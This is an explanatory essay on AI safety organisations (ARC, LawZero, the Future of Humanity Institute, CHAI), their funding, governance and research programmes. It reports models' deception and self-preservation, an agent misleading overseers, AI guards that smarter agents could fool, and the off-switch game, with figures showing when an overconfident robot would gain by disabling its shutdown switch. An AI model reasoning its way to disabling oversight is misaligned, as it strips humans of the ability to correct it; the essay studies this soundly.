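In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself a standard, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. Running N random inputs through a network gives an estimate of its average output. The expected squared error of that estimate is the variance of the outputs divided by N, so using a hundred times as many inputs cuts the typical error to a tenth. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is a conjecture that, given the right explanation of the network, a mechanistic algorithm can always do at least as well in roughly the same computing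 time. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of parameters, and as unreadable to a human. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a particular question, ARC requires good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

ARC's methods must beat sampling to be of much use, and ARC expects them to do far better on trained networks, because training creates structure that an algorithm can exploit. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10^18, so a tester would need around 10^18 inputs to measure it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. A developer could then train the model to lower the estimate without ever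 having seen a catastrophe. This matters for a product with billions of users, where even a one-in-a-million failure rate would mean many failures.

### ARC without its founder

For a time ARC also had a team, led by Beth Barnes, that tested whether existing models could do dangerous things. It examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. In September 2023 ARC announced that the team would become a separate nonprofit, which took the name METR that December. The two groups had little need of each other, because the testers depended on early access to companies' models and ARC's theorists did not. After the split, ARC worked only on its theoretical research question, where progress was slow.

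Christiano left in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Alignment Research Center, which was built on his idea, had paused hiring for its theory team that January, but Jacob Hilton and the other theorists carried on. Eric Neyman, who wrote *Competing with sampling*, reports that 2025 brought the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since Neyman first interned there in 2022. This is an insider's judgement in a post that also advertises jobs, but results support it.

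ARC began with a geometry problem, which was to estimate how much of a sphere's surface lies on the chosen side of every one of many random planes through its centre. It found a mechanistic method that competes with sampling and extended it to several related problems. It then turned to neural networks with random weights. Its algorithm for these networks carries averages, spreads and correlations from one layer to the next, and by 2026 *A Mike's-Eye View* counted it among the "crown jewels" of the approach.

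A network with random weights has learned nothing, though, so it has no learned behavior to uncover. ARC has made less progress on trained networks. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress, but no full solution, for a two-layer network in which only the second layer learns. In a discussion of his *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that the group could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. AlgZoo is a collection of tiny test models, while the largest commercial models have trillions of parameters.

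Outsiders can at least check this work more easily than the early proposals, because anyone can run an estimation algorithm and compare its accuracy and computing time with those of a sampler. Contestants for the earlier prize had to persuade staff at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that an idea was promising. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks.

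ARC has remained small. Two of its recent research posts list ten contributors in total, some of them visitors or outside collaborators. Recruits with backgrounds in computer science, mathematics or theoretical physics typically do a ten-week trial before either side commits. The visiting physicist found the group much like an academic computer science lab, with regular meetings and arguments at the whiteboard, in an office shared with fifteen to twenty other safety organisations. ARC can also give separate parts of the estimation work to outside academics who already know the relevant mathematics.

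The rest of the plan is much less developed. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes the group's ideas for finding the structure in a trained network as "half-baked", because ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. The group has spent very little time on realistic data, or on deciding what behaviour a model should be trained towards. The idea closest to the camera problem is a tool that would detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons. Work on it is mostly on hold, and nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise conjecture.

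In mid-2026 Christiano returned as executive director, with Hilton as vice-president of research. Christiano describes ARC's work as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, so the automated search that trains a network could also be used to explain it. Christiano gives the second bet less than even odds, and puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

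### LawZero and the Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal whose work helped found modern deep learning, launched LawZero in June 2025. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading models were developing dangerous behaviours such as deception and self-preservation. Companies mostly want agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach a goal. An agent could better reach its goal by misleading anyone who might stop it. Bengio proposes building what he calls Scientist AI, a system that has no goals and only estimates what is true.

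Scientist AI would try to explain why a text exists, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue the text as a person would. Given the sentence "this bridge is safe", it would consider several possible explanations, such as that the bridge is safe, that the writer made a mistake, or that the writer had a reason to lie. It would keep several such theories and weight each by how well it fits the evidence. To answer a question, it would work out the answer under each theory and report the weighted average as a probability.

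That probability can then be used to restrain other systems. As SiliconANGLE (2025) describes it, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action is harmful and block the action if the chance is above a set limit. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old files. Scientist AI gives a weight of 90 per cent to the theory that they are duplicates, in which case deleting them has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing serious harm, and 10 per cent to the theory that they are the only backup, in which case the chance is 20 per cent. The weighted average is about 2.1 per cent, so Scientist AI would block the deletion if the limit were 1 per cent. A system that used only the most probable theory would have estimated the chance at 0.1 per cent and allowed the deletion.

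Leaving out goals does not remove every difficulty with LawZero's design. The guard has to understand the plans of an agent that may be cleverer than it is. ARC's researchers raise the same problem about any detector of catastrophes, because a smarter model could find harmful outputs that the detector passes as safe. A low limit also blocks a lot of harmless work, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to raise it. Finally, someone could easily turn a pure predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably bring about some result and carrying out the answers.

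It is also unclear whether training would produce a system without goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper with a mathematical framework for a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe. Such an argument holds for any system that satisfies its assumptions, but researchers must still show that a large neural network, trained on messy data with limited computing power, satisfies them or comes close enough. They can't show this with theory alone.

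### Paying for a prototype

LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025), Bengio expected the money to pay for about 18 months of basic research. That is about $20 million a year, more than two and a half times MIRI's highest annual spending.

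The Gates Foundation added a grant in August 2025. LawZero did not disclose the amount, but The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* reports that the grant brought the total raised to more than US$35 million. LawZero said the grant would support safety benchmarks and algorithms, and that Scientist AI could also help with scientific research and drug discovery.

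Bengio had named governments as possible later backers, and they became the main ones. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) identified work like LawZero's as a possible area of cooperation. The Logic reported that Ottawa also promised support before settling on a sum. In September, LawZero (2026) announced a joint commitment from the two countries of up to C$300 million. The maximum is roughly seven times the launch money after currency conversion. The announcement came about three months before LawZero's first 18 months were due to end in December.

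Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will use the money to expand its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero already had a good source of recruits in Mila, the Québec AI institute that Bengio founded and that incubated LawZero. Many of LawZero's researchers have connections there.

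LawZero has said it chose to be a nonprofit so that market and government pressures would not compromise safety. Two governments are now its largest backers by a wide margin, and they have aims of their own. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the investment as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". For now that aim fits LawZero's needs, because LawZero wants computers and the Canadian government wants them located in Canada. If the research later needed fewer computers and more mathematicians, the government's aim would no longer match LawZero's needs.

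ARC has no comparable bill, because it mainly pays theorists' salaries, plus some computing to test formulas on small networks. Its costs are rising a little as AI gets better at mathematics, and Christiano is hiring someone to automate as much of the technical work as possible and secure access to models and compute. Using ARC's methods on a leading model, if the research succeeds, would cost far more. ARC expects that an algorithm may have to follow a network through training to explain it, because a finished network could in principle be too scrambled to analyse. *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation to use as much computing as the training, which would double the bill for a leading model to an amount only a large company or a government could pay.

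### One idea, or several

Staking a whole organisation on an idea with a 10 per cent chance of success can be reasonable because funders can back more than one organisation. If they supported ten groups whose ideas each had a 10 per cent chance, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent. Independence is hard to achieve, however. Christiano argues that most current alignment methods rest on related assumptions and could all fail together, and he puts the chance that they break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent. A group whose idea would still work in that case is worth more to the field than its own odds suggest. Even so, Christiano estimates only a modest benefit from the next few years of ARC's work, which might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

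Concentrating on one idea also helps the researchers within the group, because one result can supply the tools for the next. ARC's work on the sliced sphere led to general methods for a family of estimation problems. A department whose members each studied a separate subject would have been less likely to develop those methods, and its researchers would have had fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake.

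Everyone in a group built around one research idea has a reason to keep believing in it. The staff joined because they found the idea promising, the donors paid for it, and the founder's reputation is tied to it. Even if everyone is honest, a failing idea can survive because the group can restate it and then spend a few more years working on the new version.

ARC's history gives this objection some support. By Neyman's account, the group had no particular benchmark for its progress before the matching sampling principle, so for about four years a failure would have been hard to notice. Its work has also moved far from the tampered camera problem. This may be good research, since mathematicians often make progress by retreating to a problem they can solve. But outsiders can't easily distinguish such a retreat from drift until somebody returns to the original problem.

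But ARC has since made failure easier to recognise, because it can check whether an algorithm beats sampling. Christiano writes that the group is prepared to give up on any method that scales less well than training, and that if the whole approach fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, or by about the middle of 2027. *A Mike's-Eye View* warns that continued failure to find good examples of structure would be "a huge red flag". Few research groups commit themselves this far in public. However, these are only statements of intent, and Christiano, who would have to act on them, has more invested in the idea than anyone.

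MIRI's leaders were in a similar position in 2020, with ample money, and they declared their own programme a failure, so founders can do this. But MIRI's leaders had other work to turn to. A group with a single idea does not, so when its staff judge whether the idea has failed, they may also be deciding whether to keep their jobs. Losing those jobs would not be very hard on ARC's theorists, since many could go back to university mathematics or physics.

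Admitting failure would be much harder for LawZero, which has a Berlin office, computing contracts and public backing for its approach from two governments. Bengio has also grown more confident. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution. He said this half a year before LawZero released its safety case, and a founder's opinion of his own research is weak evidence. Testing a prototype would provide better evidence. Companies already use ordinary language models to monitor what their systems do, so testers could give one of these monitors and LawZero's prototype the same set of agent actions and count how many harmful ones each catches at the same rate of false alarms.

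## The Future of Humanity Institute: an institute inside an Oxford faculty

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Unlike MIRI, ARC and LawZero, it could not hire its own staff or hold its own money. The university, as its host institution, employed its staff and controlled its accounts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study big-picture questions about humanity's future, including how that future might be lost. AI was at first only one of several subjects it studied.

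Most of the public evidence about FHI comes from people who worked there. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there from January 2006 until it closed, wrote the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. For *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), the journalist Tom Ough interviewed Bostrom and many former staff, but the chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment and the university sent only a short statement.

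### A three-year project that kept finding money

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, its largest gift until then. A small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. Academic funders prefer subjects with a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and Sandberg writes that FHI began with none of these. FHI survived its first decade because Martin's school at Oxford extended the grant and later made a second one.

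The school's money was not enough to let the staff study whatever they liked. FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, in which FHI worked on ways of improving people's thinking. Its researchers wrote the papers they had promised and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more. Bostrom and Sandberg were also interested in enhancement for its own sake, and both had belonged to an online group of enthusiasts for it before they came to Oxford. But in a comment that Sandberg quotes, someone at the institute complained that the lack of unrestricted money forced them to chase academic grants and do less relevant work, and feared that private donors would then see that work as a reason not to give.

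Between November 2005 and July 2007, the institute produced 40 journal papers with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Staff felt strongly that their papers had to make sense to other academics. Members of the faculty also sat on appointment panels, so the same pressure affected whom Bostrom could hire.

| Years | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School | £1.3 million | Starting grant and extensions |
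| 2012–2014 | Martin School | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | Risks from shared insurance models |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £760,000 | Donations |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | Grants to FHI researchers |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.3 million | AI risk, biosecurity and long-term strategy |

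Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of FHI's funding for 2005–2016 to the Martin School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. These shares add up to 100 per cent, so they must leave out ENHANCE and the research grants that FHI staff won in 2015. The amounts used to calculate them total a little over £4 million over eleven years, less than MIRI spent in 2020.

Amlin paid FHI to study a risk to insurers, who rely on the same few computer models of hurricanes and other catastrophes. An error in one model could therefore hurt many of them at once. By 2015 FHI had a system for scoring this risk. Sandberg thought the project useful but not a natural fit for FHI, and another Oxford institute later took over the research.

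### From one chapter to a governance centre

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks, which are threats that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The chapter on AI grew into the bestselling book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. A study group discussed the drafts and wrote its own papers. By 2010 FHI was winding down most of its enhancement work because the subject seemed minor compared with catastrophic risks and AI. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. Dewey later moved to Open Philanthropy, where he examined MIRI's agenda.

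FHI spent about five years on the book, at a time when most mainstream thinkers did not expect its subject to matter soon. The Martin School's second grant was for studying long-range technological change and its effects on society, which was broad enough to cover AI. Open Philanthropy's large grants came only after the book had made the subject respectable.

FHI's technical work resembled MIRI's in some ways. Armstrong studied how to stop a system from resisting shutdown. A robot that will earn 100 points for finishing a job, and nothing if someone switches it off first, has a reason to disable the switch. Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, was to give the robot at shutdown the points it would otherwise have expected to earn, so that it would lose nothing by being switched off. But in a later paper, Armstrong and three MIRI researchers pointed out that an indifferent robot also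 has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any new machine it designs.

Other staff worked on the learning systems that companies were building. Many AI practitioners doubted that safety was a scientific subject, so FHI researchers started publishing at the practitioners' conferences. Owain Evans and two of the institute's junior scholars helped create a test of whether language models give truthful answers, and Ough reports that major developers still use it. Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued in a 2019 report that much of the field was wrong to picture advanced AI as a single agent with goals, because companies would have more use for many separate AI services. FHI could employ people who disagreed about such a basic question, which would be awkward for a group built around one research idea.

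Researchers at FHI also came to think that a technical solution would not be enough if developers had reasons not to use it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI takes the whole prize, and found that it can push teams to put speed before caution. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI to set up a programme on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. The programme became the institute's largest team.

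The programme, by then called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. Sandberg writes that it left to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administrators. GovAI said at the time that it left because DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role and the university would not let him hold both posts. The two explanations are compatible, because the job offer explains the timing and the university's rules explain why one person's new job required the whole group to move. In its relaunch announcement, GovAI said that its mission was unchanged and that greater flexibility would let it do more to bring people into the field. It was also recruiting a chief of staff, while FHI needed special permission to hire anyone.

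### Fixed terms and no teaching

Bostrom wanted to spare researchers the usual demands of academic life. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. Meetings were mostly about ideas and rarely about planning. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg explains that he stayed so long for the mixture of serious questions and play, rather than for Oxford's prestige, which other places could match.

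Few of his colleagues stayed as long. New researchers got two- or three-year contracts, and the institute offered an extension to about 30 per cent of them. Sandberg defends this policy by saying that it is practically impossible to fire anyone at Oxford. Short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who didn't fit. Sandberg adds that the policy favoured people who loved the work over careerists. It must also have put off good candidates who had children to support or a permanent post to give up, though such people don't appear in an institute's records.

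In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) added a two-year Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. Applicants for ordinary research posts had often seemed too narrow, so the programme paid promising young researchers to explore before they settled on a subject. FHI advertised about eight salaried places for a second intake, which it expected to start in spring 2021. FHI also funded doctoral students from across the university, including lawyers, engineers and zoologists.

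Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. A small core, including Bostrom, Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord, provided continuity while everyone else came and went. This arrangement can work for a long time if the institute is free to recruit. Suppose 40 people are all on first contracts and 30 per cent get an extension. The institute has to replace the other 28 within three years. If it can't hire, it shrinks to 12 people without dismissing anyone.

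### The largest grant and the freeze

Open Philanthropy's 2018 award was the largest donation in the history of the philosophy faculty. The award had conditions, though by the standards of a research council it was as generous and unrestricted as Sandberg describes. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), £6 million came up front and the rest was for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million by the last update of its grant page and made the remainder conditional on successful hiring. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, lists the scholars programme, biosecurity researchers and the governance team as the largest items.

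A funder has good reason to release money only as a group finds people worth hiring, but at FHI the faculty processed every appointment, so it could limit how much of the money the institute could use. Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant was never spent, first because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then because it stopped the hiring altogether.

In 2020, the faculty barred FHI from recruiting staff or scholars and from raising money, although it allowed occasional exceptions after negotiation. Other parts of the university seem to have been planning for growth. The university's estates office was leasing half of a converted school building for FHI and a sister institute, and the University of Oxford's *Trajan House* says the move would give both "the extra space needed to expand their activities".

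FHI moved into the building during the pandemic and shrank. The governance team left in 2021, and Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's administration and sometimes worked more than 20 hours a day, left in June 2022. By then the headcount was back to its 2017 level. The faculty replaced Singh with a part-time administrator. FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year.

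Senior staff considered several solutions: joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department, leaving the university, or handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom directed the research. None of these happened. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and some suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move to physics. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. That would have been the best time to become independent, because FHI still had most of its people and a willing funder.

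In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to ask for Hammond's computer back. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

### Bureaucracy or bad management

Former staff mostly blame the faculty for the institute's end. Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy", according to the Oxford Times. One administrator counted 308 emails needed to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior staff from outside philosophy, a serious obstacle for an institute that needed computer scientists.

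FHI also lost at least one project to delay. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting effort that advised officials in several governments. A donor offered money to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have warned of a second wave. The plan involved hiring outside software engineers, and the university found the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never took place.

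Other insiders think FHI brought much of the trouble on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior manager there, wrote that during his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university reprimanded staff for using Gmail for work and for travelling without risk assessments. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also describes a SIM card that FHI bought for a guest and forgot to cancel, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. These offences were small, but the same few administrators had to deal with each of them.

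By all accounts Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. He protected his own concentration as carefully as his researchers', and Singh knocked on his office door only seven or eight times in five years. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of FHI's standing in the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom thinks set the institute back by about a year. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, calls his leadership autocratic and much of the institute's research low in quality.

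FHI also tried and failed to bypass the faculty. It asked Open Philanthropy to propose to the vice-chancellor that the institute have more autonomy, but staff told Ough that the request was badly received. The faculty still had to process FHI's appointments afterwards, even though a main funder can usually get a university's attention.

More tact might have delayed FHI's closure, but the institute and the faculty would still have been poorly matched. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had also grown larger than the faculty, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. A philosophy faculty had little to gain from running an organisation bigger than itself. Hosting FHI may even have cost the faculty money, since foundation grants often cover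 less than the host's overheads, but neither side has given this as a reason.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, because he expected a critic to release it. In it he said that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racist slur to describe how others would hear that statement. He called the email disgusting and apologised, though some of his staff found the apology insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact colleagues or do any work for FHI. Staff who asked about the institute's future got no answer, because the university would discuss it only with Bostrom, the director. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

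The email can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before Bostrom published it. It may have affected the closure, which the faculty set in motion only months after he returned to work. Bostrom reports that when he asked, the university said the email had nothing to do with it. He was told the reason was that Oxford lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him, but its public statement says only that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that, after doing so, it decided to close FHI.

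A shortage of administrators is a plausible reason to limit an institute's growth, and it fits Sandberg's account of the unspent grant, but it is a less convincing reason to close a group that had already shrunk so much. Within four months, Oxford also announced a new laboratory for big-picture thinking about AI, in the same faculty but with entirely different staff. The university has never publicly explained why the faculty imposed the freeze or what FHI would have had to do to end it.

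The Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018, belonged to the same faculty as FHI, moved into the same building and studied some of the same questions, but it published in a more conventional academic style. It was still open when Ough's book came out, and its survival seemed to support the critics of FHI's management until it too closed at the end of July 2025. Its farewell notice gives no cause, but the comparison no longer shows that a better-managed institute would have been safe.

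### What the final report recommends

Sandberg accepts part of the blame on the institute's behalf. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and several times seriously misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. He advises any group inside a larger body to find friendly insiders who can interpret each side to the other. He also thinks FHI kept its informal habits for too long. A group of four can work without much structure, but he says FHI somewhat failed to add the managers and clear delegation that a group of 40 needs.

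Sandberg recommends hiring administrators who are curious about the research, because FHI's best ones joined the discussions and helped to write papers. He also warns against insisting on conventional credentials, because doing so at Oxford kept out several people from under-represented groups. One member doubts that anyone could rebuild FHI by following such a list, since it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. Sandberg does not think every institute should last. He regrets that FHI closed when it could have done much more, but he is glad that it did not continue merely for the sake of surviving.

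Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than big funding. FHI's history gives this some support. It turned to AI and produced *Superintelligence* in a decade when its main funders gave it about £400,000 a year, while much of its later £13.3 million grant went unused. The comparison is somewhat unfair to large grants, because the hiring freeze would also have stopped FHI from spending a small grant on new staff, and the later money did help build the governance team that became GovAI. Even when a grant has no restrictions, the host institution can prevent the group from using it to hire anyone. Some university groups partly avoid this problem by asking an outside nonprofit to hire people and buy equipment for them, as one in Berkeley does.

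## The Center for Human-Compatible AI: a professor-led centre at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science there and co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched it in 2016. He wanted to change how researchers design AI, so that people would keep control even of machines that make better decisions than they do. CHAI consists mainly of professors with their own university posts, their doctoral students, and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate), whereas the Future of Humanity Institute had researchers whose jobs depended on it.

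The professors would keep their jobs if CHAI lost every grant. They also have other research interests, which no director can order them to drop. Russell's *Progress Report* (2020) lists a paper by Joseph Halpern of Cornell and two colleagues on how networked computers can agree on a leader, a topic that has little to do with controlling advanced AI.

Students do much of CHAI's research and leave when they finish their degrees. CHAI's *Our People*, an undated staff page, gives dates for 13 former doctoral students, who took four to seven years to finish, or about five and a half on average. Not all of that time went to safety research; Rohin Shah, for example, started in 2014 on programming languages and joined CHAI only in his fourth year. A question that takes ten years to research therefore has to pass through at least two students, and the second has to rely on papers and the professor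 to learn what the first knew.

In September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated academics, about 30 doctoral students and postdocs, and a staff of five. The faculty has been fairly stable. Seven of the eight professors named in the founding grant are still on the staff page, but the page is a poor guide to who is active, since one entry still describes a psychologist's move to Princeton in July 2018 as a future event.

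### Ten years of grants

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5.56 million over five years to launch CHAI. The foundation had struggled to evaluate MIRI's mathematics that year, but Russell's standing was easy to judge. It knew of no other mainstream academic of his seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI.

Its other reasons were about building a field. It expected a centre to make AI safety easier to learn about, let researchers already interested in the subject spend more time on it, and establish it firmly within machine learning. CHAI could do all of this even if Russell's theory turned out to be wrong.

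Russell estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. He already had roughly $2.1 million from other sources, but $1.5 million was spread over ten years and he had uses for most of the rest. He would not have announced a centre without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy also thought long-term support would help him recruit.

When it made the grant, the foundation forecast a 50 per cent chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would think CHAI's reputation reasonably good. The grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, so CHAI needed other donors to reach $2 million. The foundation was evidently satisfied overall, because in 2021 it renewed its support for another five years. The renewal is worth $11.96 million, a figure last updated in April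 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, or a third of the budget Russell had once hoped for.

The five-year grant from 2021 should end in 2026, and neither CHAI nor the foundation appears to have announced a successor. CHAI was still active in the summer, when it invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop. Some of its members now receive funding separately. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records a gift of $775,000 in February 2025 to the laboratory of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding professors. Several students have also won fellowships from outside bodies such as the Hertz Foundation and the Cooperative AI programme.

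If no large grant follows, CHAI is more likely to shrink slowly than to close. The professors would stay and could support some students from their own grants, but CHAI would find it harder to pay postdocs and staff or take on new students. A professor-led centre is cheap for a donor because universities pay the professors. Open Philanthropy's direct grants to CHAI, including a $200,000 supplement for student and postdoc research, total $17.7 million for a decade, less than LawZero planned to spend in a year.

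### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a separate nonprofit that hires people and buys equipment for university researchers. Donors give money to BERI, and the researchers get the staff and equipment without going through the university's procedures.

sawyer (2022), writing from inside BERI in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, gives mostly mundane examples of what it does. BERI might hire a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, pay a contractor abroad or order from a supplier that the university doesn't support. sawyer argues that this also helps morale, because researchers can get on with tasks they care about. Russell's executive assistant works at CHAI but is a BERI employee.

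Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* describes a 2017 grant of $403,890 to BERI, mainly for contractors and part-time staff. The foundation had the impression that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on such help. It later gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine-learning engineers for CHAI, after professors and students suggested that more engineering would speed up the research. Further grants included $705,000 over two years for engineers and general support, $1.13 million for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator for it, and $500,000 for interns. The five grants total about $3 million, a sizeable addition to CHAI's funding through the university.

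BERI cannot admit doctoral students or appoint professors as a host institution can, so a hiring freeze like Oxford's would still stop a centre from replacing people who leave. It also gives CHAI little protection against losing its main funder, because the same foundation has funded both.

### Assistance games

CHAI's central idea starts from a criticism of what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. A social media company, for instance, may design its software to maximise the time people spend on the site. The software then takes no account of anything the objective leaves out, such as whether users become angrier or more extreme.

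Russell proposes that a machine should try to achieve what people want while remaining uncertain what that is, and should treat their behaviour as evidence of it. The mathematical version is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same score. The score depends on the person's preferences, which only the person knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, published the first version in 2016 with Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

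The machine begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for what the person might want. Suppose a shopping assistant assigns equal probability to its owner caring most about price and caring most about quality. Someone who cares most about quality picks the expensive apples 80 per cent of the time, and someone who cares most about price picks them 20 per cent of the time. If the owner picks the expensive apples once, the assistant should raise its probability for quality from 50 to 80 per cent. A second such choice raises it to 94 per cent.

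The person can also teach the robot on purpose. In later work, Jaime Fernández Fisac and colleagues modelled a person who chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and a robot that interprets those actions accordingly. Their results suggested that this made the robot a better collaborator.

### When a machine should let people switch it off

The best-known application is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and the same three colleagues published in 2017. A robot is deciding whether to take an action. Its owner can switch it off, but the robot can disable the switch first. The question is whether a robot whose only goal is a high score for its owner would disable the switch.

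Suppose a gardening robot is about to cut down an old tree. Cutting it down is worth +10 to the owner if they want it gone and −10 if they love it. The robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner wants it gone.

| The robot's choice | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and cut | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Leave the switch working and start | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

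The third choice scores best because the owner knows whether the cutting would do harm and will stop the robot only if it would. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, which Stuart Armstrong's indifferent robot did not.

Real owners make mistakes. If this owner decides wrongly 10 per cent of the time, whatever the right decision is, the third choice scores 5, which is still better than 2. With equal stakes like these, leaving the switch alone beats disabling it as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 60 per cent sure should leave the switch to any owner who errs less than 40 per cent of the time. But a robot that is 99 per cent sure would score 9.8 by disabling the switch and only 9.4 by leaving it to an owner who errs 5 per cent of the time.

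A follow-up paper, *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, found that systems perform best when they obey some of the time but not always. Russell concludes that if some disobedience improves results, commercial pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users.

The obvious weakness is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure but the evidence justifies only 60 per cent. It expects to score 9.8 by disabling the switch, but it will average 2, whereas it would have averaged 5.5 by leaving the switch alone. A machine with a bad enough prior can come to believe that it knows exactly what people want. It then has no reason to listen to them, so the safeguard fails when people need it most.

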